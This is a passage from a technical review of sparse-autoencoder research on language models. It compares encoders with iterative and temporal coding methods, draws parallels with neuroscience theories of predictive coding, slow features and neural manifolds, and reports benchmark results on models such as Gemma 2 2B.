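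The theorem requires exact values for every possible sparse code, and it doesn't specify how large the error must be. An encoder could do well on the combinations of concepts that were common in training and badly on the rest.

### Combinations that training never included

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with artificial data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. To measure compositional generalisation, they withheld certain combinations of active sources during training and then tested on them. In the simplest case, source 1 appears with source 2 and source 2 with source 3 during training, but 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. The task is to tell whether source 1's strength is above 0.5.

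A made-up example shows how even a perfect linear probe can fail. Take the red, green and blue directions from earlier, 120° apart in a plane, and train only on red with green and green with blue. A probe at right angles to green computes

0.87 × red − 0.87 × blue.

With a threshold of 0.43, the encoder makes no mistakes in training, where red and blue never appear together. When red is at 0.9 and blue is at 0.6, it returns 0.26 and misses the red. A sparse solver given the three directions would recover the strengths of both colors.

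In the experiments, a solver given the true dictionary classified about 97% of the withheld combinations correctly at every size, up to 10,000 sources, so the information was present in the compressed data. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over a probe on the data itself, and more training data didn't help the SAEs. In a test with 100 sources, ten active at a time, a method that alternates between solving for codes and updating the dictionary improved its match with the true sources from about 0.5 to 0.98 as its training data grew to 1,000 examples, while the SAEs remained well behind.

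To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with the solver. They tried starting the solver from zero and from the encoder's code, but neither meaningfully improved recovery of the sources. The learned atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no inference method could compensate for. The alternating method also failed on large problems. With up to 500 sources, it beat the linear probe on new combinations, 0.92 to 0.83, but with 5,000 sources, its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

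A better solver can't fix a wrong dictionary. Suppose training replaced b in the earlier dictionary with an atom halfway between a and b, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The input a + 0.5b is then 0.5a plus 0.71 times the new atom. The reconstruction is perfect and the total activity is 1.21, less than the 1.5 of the true code, so the solver returns the wrong description. Atoms that combine a common pair of concepts cause problems when one of the concepts appears with something else.

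Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives inference a larger role, crediting hybrid methods that progressively undo amortisation with recovering performance on the new combinations. Replacing the encoder after training also can't show what a better encoder would have done during training, when the encoder's mistakes determine how the atoms change.

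The Top-2 code from the first example shows this. The dictionary was correct, but the code used a and c, which left an error of (−0.35, 0.15, −0.53). The cortical model's learning rule moves each active atom in proportion to this error. At a learning rate of 0.1, a would shift from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.97, 0.02, −0.05) and c would also shift, while b, which was present in the input, would not change. Poor inference can damage a good dictionary, so the two problems are hard to separate.

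### Better solvers on language models

Nobody knows a language model's true dictionary, so researchers have to compare methods on practical tasks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on the codes from their alternating method, on TopK SAE codes and on raw activations, using eight collections of texts. For Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.4% with the alternating method and 92.2% with each of the other two, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. For Gemma 2 2B, it was 95.8% with the alternating method, 94.6% with the SAE and 95.6% with raw activations. The advantage over the SAE appeared on all eight collections, but probes on raw activations did nearly as well. The test contained no withheld combinations, because no public benchmark has them for natural text.

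Matching-pursuit SAEs, introduced in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), subtract each chosen atom's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin (2025) tried them on Gemma 2 2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. They reconstructed activations better than standard designs with the same number of active latents, but they were worse at detecting concepts with one latent or with 16. They also suffered more from absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over a general latent's cases. Training took roughly a day, compared with about two hours for a standard SAE. Chanin describes the comparison as not rigorous, but suspects that a more powerful encoder lowers the loss further without finding the model's concepts. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose a one-pass encoder.

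Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. They blame amortised inference for common faults including absorption, dead latents and latents that are active too often. They let a solver refine or replace the encoder's code, and report that many indicators of these faults improved significantly.

The detailed results in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* are mixed, however. Extra solver steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed their probing scores. Solving for the codes from scratch increased concept splitting in TopK SAEs on Gemma and produced more dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. But on Pythia-160M, solver-based codes made targeted probes more selective and generally improved interventions. Sun and colleagues also propose a compromise that gives each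 group of latents its own encoder. It eliminated dead latents on Gemma but scored below a standard SAE in probing.

### Changing inference and learning together

Most of these attempts improved inference but left the rule for learning atoms as it was. Hadi Vafaii, Tejas Rao and colleagues, among them Olshausen, Klindt and Chanin, changed both in BeFOND, a method they presented in October 2026. It has no encoder. It assumes that each concept is either present or absent, and estimates a probability rᵢ for each one. If the noise has a variance of one in every dimension, their inference rule simplifies to

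rate of change of uᵢ = dᵢ·x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ)rⱼ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰)

rᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−uᵢ)).

Here uᵢ is the log odds that concept i is present, and uᵢ⁰ is its value before the input arrives. The match with the input and the lateral inhibition are the same as in the locally competitive algorithm. The term ½‖dᵢ‖² discourages using large atoms without enough evidence. The leak pulls uᵢ towards uᵢ⁰ with strength β, instead of towards zero.

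Suppose the same four atoms receive the input a + b, with a noise variance of 0.05, β = 1 and a prior probability of 10% for each concept. The lower noise multiplies the evidence by 20. c's score alone gives it log-odds of −2.2 + 20 × (0.96 − 0.5) = 7.0, which is near certainty. Once a and b are almost certain, their inhibition cancels c's score, and its log-odds fall to −2.2 + 20 × (0 − 0.5) = −12.2, a probability of about 1 in 200,000.

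Statisticians call this explaining away. In an example from Vafaii and colleagues, wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler doesn't wet the roof. If the grass were dry, the wet roof would have little bearing on whether the sprinkler had been on.

A one-pass encoder can't express this dependence, because it gives the roof one fixed weight in the sprinkler's score. Vafaii and colleagues prove this limitation for data made of on/off concepts and Gaussian noise. If an atom is neither parallel nor at right angles to some other atom, no function of a single weighted sum of the input gives the correct probability of its concept for every input. This is because the direction in which the evidence for the concept grows fastest depends on the input, while a single weighted sum always grows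 fastest in the same direction. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs once they use a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, where each latent's activity depends on how the others rank, but these can still select the wrong atom, as the first example shows.

### Learning rare concepts

Ordinary training adjusts an atom only when its latent is active, so the atom for a concept present in one of every 10,000 activations moves, on average, a thousand times more slowly than the atom for a concept present in one of every ten, even if both atoms are equally wrong. If the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to 1/i, the slowest part of a dictionary with 16,384 atoms needs at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, lowers this minimum ratio to about 128 in a simplified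 analysis.

BeFOND divides the update by how often latents are active, separately and in pairs. This is an example of a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities and not by how much it changes the parameters. In symbols, if D* is the best dictionary for a batch of data and E is the matrix of average products of latent activities, then

ordinary gradient: change in D = −η(D − D*)E

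natural gradient: change in D = −η(D − D*).

Without E, common and rare atoms approach their targets at the same rate. The theorem holds the inferred code fixed and assumes that the prior's predictions about activity match the inferred activity, which will be only roughly true during training. The correction also doesn't add examples of a rare concept, so its target D* remains less certain even if the atom reaches it quickly.

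In tests on artificial data with 16,384 true concepts in 768 dimensions, BeFOND recovered the dictionary and detected the rarest quarter of concepts better than the alternatives. In separate tests that varied the overlap between concepts, recovery without the lateral connections worsened as overlap increased. Restoring only the inhibitory connections reversed much of this decline, while restoring only the excitatory ones activated nearly every latent. This is the clearest evidence that the competition itself helps, and not just the extra computation.

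### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how accurately a probe could detect a concept from a single latent, averaged over 113 tasks. They also used RAVEL, a test of whether an intervention can change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, without changing the others. The results for dictionaries of 524,288 latents were as follows.

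| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass SAE on the same data | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Google's published JumpReLU SAE | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference, atoms learned with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

BeFOND matched the accuracy of Google's SAE after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion that Google used. Its accuracy also rose by 1.8 percentage points when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, compared with about 0.6 for the one-pass SAEs. The differences in accuracy were smaller with five latents per probe, and the ranking of the methods on two other measures of detection changed with dictionary size.

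The developers ran these tests themselves, and other groups have had no time to repeat them. Chanin helped to create both benchmarks, and Klindt also worked on the amortisation-gap theorem and the study of withheld combinations, so much of the case for better inference comes from a small group of researchers. The comparison with Google's SAE also isn't quite like for like, because BeFOND used activations rescaled to remove their correlations, while Google's SAE kept its own preprocessing. Equal probing performance after 6 million tokens doesn't show that the latents have settled, and in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, an ordinary SAE's latents had not settled after 5 million.

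BeFOND needs more computation per token than a standard encoder. It used ten rounds of inference in these tests, and each round calculates a reconstruction, then compares the remaining error with every atom. With 524,288 atoms of 2,304 numbers each, each of these two steps takes about 1.2 billion multiplications. A straightforward implementation would need about 20 such steps per token, against one for a standard encoder, and updating the dictionary takes further computation. Training on a thousandth of the tokens could more than make up for this, but searching billions of tokens for a concept afterwards would still require the extra inference on every token. Vafaii and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation.

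In the last row of the table, iterative inference with ordinary learning did worse than the one-pass SAEs on both measures, which fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' diagnosis. This suggests that the benefit on language models has come from combining competition with a better rule for learning atoms. That rule isn't part of the 1996 cortical model, whose updates also depend on how often a unit is active. The gain was 1.5 percentage points for detecting a concept with one latent and 7.9 for changing one attribute while leaving others alone. Competition looks more valuable for interventions, because changing a latent that responds to its neighbours' concepts is likely to change those concepts too.

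## Prediction and slow change: coding theories that use time

Competition removes the part of a latent's score that other latents already account for in the same activation. Earlier words can also account for part of an activation. After twenty tokens of French, the next one is very likely to be French, but standard SAEs and iterative sparse-coding solvers don't use this. Two theories of the brain rely on such regularities. In predictive coding, neurons signal what their context did not predict. In slow feature analysis, a system finds the lasting properties of the world by looking for whatever changes slowly.

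### Neurons that signal errors

Rao and Ballard (1999), in *Predictive coding in the visual cortex*, modelled vision as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. Downward connections carry the predictions, and upward connections carry the errors (the differences between predicted and actual activity). Koch and Poggio (1999), in *Predicting the visual world*, summed up the principle as signalling only unexpected features to the next stage.

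In a simplified form of the model, a level with code z predicts its input x as Dz, as in sparse coding, while the level above predicts that the code will be z*. The code then changes according to

rate of change of z = Dᵀ(x − Dz) + c(z* − z),

where c sets the weight of the prediction from above. The first term is the error from below, which also drives the iterative solvers. The second pulls the code towards what the wider context suggests.

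After training on natural images, the network had receptive fields like those of simple cells, and some of the units that carried errors showed end-stopping, meaning they responded less to longer lines. An edge in a natural image is usually part of a longer contour, so the level above, which covers a larger area, predicts a long line. A short line therefore leaves much more error than a long one.

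The main objection is that other mechanisms have the same effect. Zhu and Rozell obtained end-stopping from competition within a single layer, without any predictions from above, so end-stopping isn't evidence that the cortex has separate neurons for errors. Rao and Ballard also used still images, and their model made its predictions from spatial context. For speech or text, the predictions would have to come from earlier input.

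### Looking for what changes slowly

When a dog runs past, the signal from each receptor in the eye fluctuates from moment to moment, but the dog remains a dog. In 1991, Földiák proposed a learning rule that uses a running average of each unit's recent activity, so that views seen in quick succession come to activate the same unit. Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski developed slow feature analysis, a more general method, in 2002. It searches for functions y₁, y₂, … of the input that minimise

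average of (rate of change of yᵢ)²,

on condition that each function has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and that no two are correlated.

Suppose a film shows a dog for four frames and a cat for the next four. A signal for the animal might be 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, and the brightness of one pixel might be 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1. Both meet the conditions on mean and variance. The average squared change between frames is 0.57 for the animal and 2.86 for the pixel, so the method selects the animal signal. Without the condition on variance, it would select a constant signal, which has zero change but carries no information.

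Wiskott and Sejnowski trained a hierarchical network in this way on simple one-dimensional patterns that moved across a simulated retina. It learned to represent a pattern independently of its position, and after training on only a few patterns, it could do the same for new ones. The main objection is that the features that change slowly aren't always the important ones. Daylight changes more slowly than the animals in view, but the animals may matter more, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

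### Why a standard SAE ignores order

Shuffling the token activations in an SAE's training data would leave its average loss unchanged. Although each activation contains context, because the transformer's attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into later ones, the SAE's assumptions about which codes are likely don't depend on the order of the tokens.

Lubana and colleagues derive these assumptions from the penalty, which the SAE adds up token by token. On the Bayesian reading of sparse coding, adding up a penalty over units implies a prior under which the units are independent. Adding it up over tokens does the same for tokens, so the prior for a whole text is

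P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × …,

where zₜ is now the entire code for token t and R is its penalty. Every factor has the same form, so the prior also expects as many active latents at the first token as at the five-hundredth.

If 2% of tokens are French, a prior that treats tokens as independent gives ten French tokens in a row a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. In real text the probability isn't far below 2%, because French tokens come in long runs. An SAE can still activate its French latent ten times in a row if that helps reconstruct the activations. The mismatch matters most when the limit on active latents is tight, because the SAE has to use part of that limit on French again at every token.

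### How much an activation shares with its past

Lubana and colleagues checked both assumptions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of directions over which they spread, by comparing activations at the same position in many texts. If pᵢ is the share of the total squared length that lies along the ith principal direction, their measure is

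dimension = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Activations spread evenly over four directions have a dimension of 4. If 97% of the spread lies along one direction and 1% along each of three others, the dimension is about 1.06. In both models, the dimension rose steadily along the sequence, but it stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and need denser codes. The measure doesn't quite establish this, because it captures how activations vary across texts rather than how many concepts each one contains. If every activation contained exactly one of 100 equally common concepts with perpendicular directions, the dimension would still be 100. Texts that begin alike and then diverge could produce the same rise in dimension.

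The second measurement was how much of an activation's variance can be captured by a weighted sum of earlier activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, it was up to 80%. The calculation uses the current activation to choose the best weights, so this is not a forecast. Having 500 vectors to combine also raises the figure. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 22% of a vector with no preferred direction, and real activations do have preferred directions, which should raise the share further. Even so, a figure near 80% is hard to reconcile with independent codes.

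### Temporal Feature Analysis

To make use of this overlap, Lubana and colleagues designed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. It first computes a rough code v = ReLU(Dᵀx) for every token so far. An attention layer then compares the current token's code with the earlier ones and averages the earlier codes, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The average is the predictable code p. An ordinary SAE encoder, either TopK or BatchTopK, handles what is left:

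n = TopK(Dᵀ(x − Dp))

x′ = D(p + n).

Training minimises the squared error of x′ and limits or penalises only the novel code n. Under this prior, only the novel codes have to be independent over time.

Suppose three perpendicular atoms of length one represent French, legal language and surnames. Two earlier tokens have the codes (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the current token, a surname in a French contract, has the activation (2, 1, 1.5). If the attention weights on the earlier tokens are 0.75 and 0.25, the predictable code is (2, 0.75, 0), which leaves (0, 0.25, 1.5). If the novel code can have only one active latent, it is (0, 0, 1.5), and the squared error is about 0.06. A standard SAE with one active latent would represent only French, with a squared error of 3.25.

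After training on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations on web text as well as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length, but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, compared with 66% for the novel part. The predictable part therefore seems to supply a large, slowly changing background, while the novel part seems to supply most of the differences between tokens.

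The researchers tested whether this background follows the structure of texts, using 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote with sharp boundaries between events. Predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events, while novel codes and standard SAE codes had low similarity in both cases. In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through each conversation. The predictable codes scored about 2 on a measure of how much a path winds, and the other codes scored 25 to 30. The researchers computed these scores on a two-dimensional map of the codes, which can distort distances.

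Garden-path sentences lead readers towards the wrong grammatical reading. In "The old man the boat", "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb. Clustering the predictable codes grouped the words by the correct reading, whereas clustering standard SAE codes grouped them by the misleading one. A larger test used 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For the predictable codes, the similarities between phrases were almost the same in both versions, but for the other codes they differed strongly. This is weak evidence that the predictable codes capture grammar, because averaging over earlier tokens makes neighbouring phrases alike whatever the sentence's structure.

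In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a random walk through a small network of words such as "apple" and "car", from which it can learn which words are neighbours. The predictable codes formed a map of the network. The researchers then replaced the final word's position on this map with another word's, which changed the model's next prediction as expected for four of the nine words. The same edit with other kinds of code did not work.

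The method assumes that the novel codes are independent over time, which Lubana and colleagues think may be wrong. They also report that at a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part contributed little compared with the novel part. They suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token, in which case a standard SAE might suit those layers better.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

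Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a route closer to slow feature analysis. They assume that the subject of a text changes slowly and its grammar quickly, and reserve 20% of the latents for the slow part. Training asks these high-level latents to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and all the latents to reconstruct it together. It also adds a contrastive term, which rewards high-level codes that resemble the code of the previous token more than those of tokens from other texts:

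−log( e^(s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)) / sum over j of e^(s(zₜ, zⱼ)) ).

Here z is the high-level code only, s is cosine similarity, and j runs over the previous token's code and codes from elsewhere in the batch. With one other text in the batch, similarities of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text give a value of 0.37. If the code were constant, both similarities would be 1 and the value would rise to 0.69. The comparison therefore prevents a constant code, as the variance condition does in slow feature analysis.

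Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents and 20 active per token. They trained probes on the codes of exam questions to identify the subject, the particular question and each word's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than standard ones on subject and question, with little or no loss on parts of speech. The comparison included Matryoshka SAEs, which had the same 20:80 split but no contrastive term, so the split alone doesn't explain the gain. In a steering test with 30 latents, Temporal SAEs gave a better balance between introducing the concept and keeping the text coherent.

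When the researchers replaced the contrastive term with a simple penalty on change, accuracy on Pythia fell by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for question. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, accuracy rose by 11 points for question but fell by 2 for subject and 10 for part of speech. The high-level latents therefore seem to mark which passage a token belongs to as well as what the passage is about.

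Reconstruction was only slightly worse in the original experiments, but the drop was larger when Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik retrained the methods for *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The table gives the share of variance explained on Gemma 2 2B. The test texts and settings differ, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Lubana and colleagues (web text) | Bhalla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
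|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Temporal SAE | | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.79 | | 0.62 |
| Persistent SAE | | | 0.73 |

On Pythia, Luo and colleagues found that the Temporal SAE's high-level latents changed more abruptly than its low-level ones. The high-level latents are meant to change more smoothly, and Bhalla and colleagues had reported that they did. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis added about a billion parameters, and the method's combined code had thousands of non-zero entries per token because nothing limits how many the predictable part can have. When the decoder could use only the 20 largest entries, the variance explained on Gemma fell to 0.29.

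### Averaging or predicting

Both methods decide in advance which part of the code should be slow. Luo and colleagues let each latent learn its own timescale. A Persistent SAE computes a sparse value aₜ for each latent as usual, but reconstructs the activation from a running average,

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ,

which has the same form as the average in Földiák's rule of 1991. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts for each latent separately. Most latents became fast. On Pythia-160M the median λ was about 0.13, so only 13% of a latent's state survives to the next token. A slow latent for cosmology in Gemma 2 2B had a λ of 0.918, which still halves its state about every eight tokens.

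The slowest latents were good at identifying a text's subject. In a sequence spliced from four subjects, the average similarity between tokens was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The difference was only 0.03 for the same latents before averaging, so the averaging produced most of the separation in this example. A probe on the slow latents could also detect a malicious instruction hidden in a document, even hundreds of tokens after it had appeared, when the accuracy of probes on standard latents had fallen towards chance. Because the state fades within tens of tokens, Luo and colleagues think that the same latents also become active again later, as the language model itself retains the context.

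Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the assumption of smoothness because they observe that latents for abstract concepts often respond at scattered tokens rather than continuously. They average the activations over one speaker's turn in a conversation and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. For the answer "The highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9 is 95", the latents included one for wrong answers to digit puzzles. The latents of a per-token SAE covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, but a language model judge also rated the turn-level descriptions as more complete in a larger comparison. Averaging loses the detail of individual tokens, so the SAE can't reconstruct their activations.

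*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates averaging from prediction. The team trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighbouring passage that the model processed separately, so the encoder has no access to its target. This makes Cross-Chunk closer to real prediction than Temporal Feature Analysis, whose attention layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens matter.

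Averaging alone produced more abstract latents. In random samples, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents represented a stable high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE. Prediction helped with other tasks. Given a passage, Cross-Chunk ranked its neighbour among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE, even though the two passages shared few words. Cross-Chunk was trained on a task similar to matching neighbours, but it also did best at classifying scientific papers by field, including papers from later years.

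Wang and colleagues also searched each dictionary for a latent that detects backtracking, where a writer gives up one plan for another. On ordinary reasoning passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning they tested. But when they removed cue words such as "wait" and kept the change of plan, its backtracking latent detected fewer than 5% of cases, while Mean-Chunk's detected 66%. This matters for work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which uses Temporal SAEs to follow reasoning during reinforcement learning, because a latent that seems to track reasoning may be tracking the words that usually accompany it.

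### Correlated text or predictive coding?

A language model learns to predict the next token, but predictive coding also requires the network to subtract its prediction internally and pass on the error. Temporal Feature Analysis does the subtraction itself, after the model has computed its activations. Those activations still contain the predictable part, which is why earlier tokens can account for so much of them. If the layers passed on only errors, neighbouring activations should have little in common. Lubana and colleagues' measurement therefore counts against a literal version of predictive coding, at least for the activations that pass between layers. Some components within a layer might still compute errors.

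Correlations in the text explain much of the rest. Using standard SAEs, Luo and colleagues measured how long an activation stays aligned with a latent's atom after the latent is active. In natural documents, the alignment at 100 tokens was about 23% of its value at one token, according to their fitted curves. In a control made of sentences from different documents, it was 1% to 2%. Activations thus stay similar while the text stays on its subject, as they would in any system that keeps track of the subject.

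Text can't be the whole explanation, because models differ on the same kind of text. The median λ of Persistent SAEs rose from 0.125 for Pythia-160M to 0.338 for Pythia-12B, so larger models seem to retain context for longer. Retaining context is different from predicting from it, though, and past latents added very little to what a standard SAE could already reconstruct. On Gemma 2 2B, the previous token's latents removed about 0.4% of the remaining error, and latents from 16 tokens back removed about 0.02%.

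A better test of predictive coding would present the same word in contexts that make it more or less expected, while keeping the subject constant. If a component signals errors, its output should grow as the word becomes less expected, and later layers should depend on that output. Transformers with random weights would be a useful control for the temporal methods, as they were for standard SAEs. Any event boundaries or smooth paths the methods found there would come from the text rather than from anything the model had learned.

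## Concepts as curves, surfaces and trees

The temporal methods let a code depend on earlier tokens, but each latent still stands for one direction, and only its strength can vary. Some properties don't fit this form. A compass heading returns to its starting point after 360°, a position in a room needs two coordinates, and every dog is an animal. Neuroscientists had to deal with the first two cases once they could record from many cells at once.

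### Rings and doughnuts in the brain

A head-direction cell fires when an animal's head points in a particular direction, which varies from cell to cell. The activity of 100 such cells at one moment is a point in a space with 100 axes. As the animal turns, the point moves along a loop, because similar headings produce similar patterns and a full turn brings back the original pattern. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues recovered this loop from recordings in mice without using the headings. The activity stayed on the loop during REM sleep.

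A curve or surface on which a set of activity patterns lies is called a manifold. The manifold is more complicated for grid cells, which are in a region next to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, so the module's activity pattern repeats whenever the animal moves by one lattice step. Because the pattern repeats in two independent directions, the manifold is a torus, a surface that closes on itself in two directions, like that of a doughnut. In 2022, Richard Gardner, Edvard Moser and colleagues recorded hundreds of grid cells in rats and found that each module's activity lay on a torus in different environments and during sleep. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, so the shape probably comes from the connections between the cells.

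Each place cell in the hippocampus typically fires when the animal is in one patch of an environment. The patches overlap and cover the space, so the few cells active at any moment indicate where the animal is.

In 2019, Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued that the population, rather than the single neuron, is the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. They called this the neural population doctrine, in contrast to Barlow's neuron doctrine. In 2021, SueYeon Chung and Larry Abbott argued that the geometry of a population's activity shows what later stages can do with it. For example, the activity patterns produced by all the views of a dog form one manifold, and those produced by all the views of a cat form another. A downstream neuron can separate the two manifolds more easily if both are small and spread in few dimensions.

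Single-cell tuning still matters. As Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Xue-Xin Wei explained in 2021, the tuning of the cells determines the geometry, but different tunings can produce the same geometry. Two units with activities cos θ and sin θ trace a circle as the heading θ changes. Twelve units that each follow cos(θ − θᵢ), with evenly spaced preferred headings θᵢ, trace a larger copy of the same circle. The heading can still be recovered after losing any one of the twelve units, but not after losing either unit of the pair.

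Connections between individual cells also explain where a ring comes from. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim, Vivek Jayaraman and colleagues used light to excite a few head-direction cells in flies. Activity built up around those cells and died away elsewhere on the ring, as expected if nearby cells excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other.

### Circles and counts in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of similar shapes in language models. The paper defines a concept as irreducible, meaning that it needs several dimensions, if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent. A set of dog breeds with one direction each is also reducible, because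 no dog belongs to two breeds. A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (when one is at its maximum, the other has to be zero) and at most points neither is zero.

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for concepts that form shapes such as circles. An SAE that activates few latents at a time needs many atoms to cover a circle, and these atoms point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped similar atoms, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

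The closest counterpart to place cells comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first appeared October 2025), a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits.

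The researchers used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents for the character count. One was active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents were active together. The ranges were wider at higher counts, which also happens when animals judge numbers.

The average activations for the 150 possible counts formed a twisting curve rather than a line, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A weighted sum of the activation's entries still predicted the count, explaining 98.5% of its variance. The ten latents alone rebuilt the curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. Removing the six dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with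 the average for another count, this changed whether the model predicted a line break.

A curve helps the model compare two counts. An attention head compares vectors through their dot product. If the count and the line width were plain numbers on a line, the dot product would be their product, which grows with both. On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between the two vectors and is highest when they point the same way. In a simplified version with 2° per character, a count of 45 lies at 90° and a width of 50 lies at 100°. A head that rotates every count by 10° then responds most strongly when five characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform such rotations, with different heads covering different distances from the end of the line.

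### Between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through the seven weekday points doesn't show that the model represents anything between them. Engels and colleagues reported that "early" and "late" in the day shift the representation towards the neighbouring weekday, which would make the circle continuous. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in three models and reached a different conclusion.

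They averaged the activations for each weekday, fitted a closed curve through the seven averages, and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. They then measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28. The effect was weakest at the seven weekdays, and these low-sensitivity zones extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found low sensitivity where activations normally occur, so this suggests that the model treats the weekdays as seven separate states.

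The gaps between weekdays on the circle also had no natural use. In sentences such as "It was 3 p.m. on Tuesday", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Steering halfway towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted, but steering along a direction outside the plane changed it by one or two hours. In tens of thousands of web excerpts, the activations formed seven clusters with few points between them.

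When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly. Smooth changes in a model's output are therefore weak evidence that it represents intermediate values, because the final steps that turn an activation into probabilities can also produce them. The result doesn't necessarily apply to character counts, where all 150 values occur in text. It does suggest that ordinary latents suit the weekdays better than the circle first implied, though seven unrelated directions would not capture the order of the days.

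### The shapes that an encoder can separate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which shapes different SAEs can represent. It borrows the term "receptive field" for the set of activations on which a latent is active. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, the receptive fields are roughly cones, which suit concepts that differ in angle. Using TopK also means assuming that all concepts need the same number of latents.

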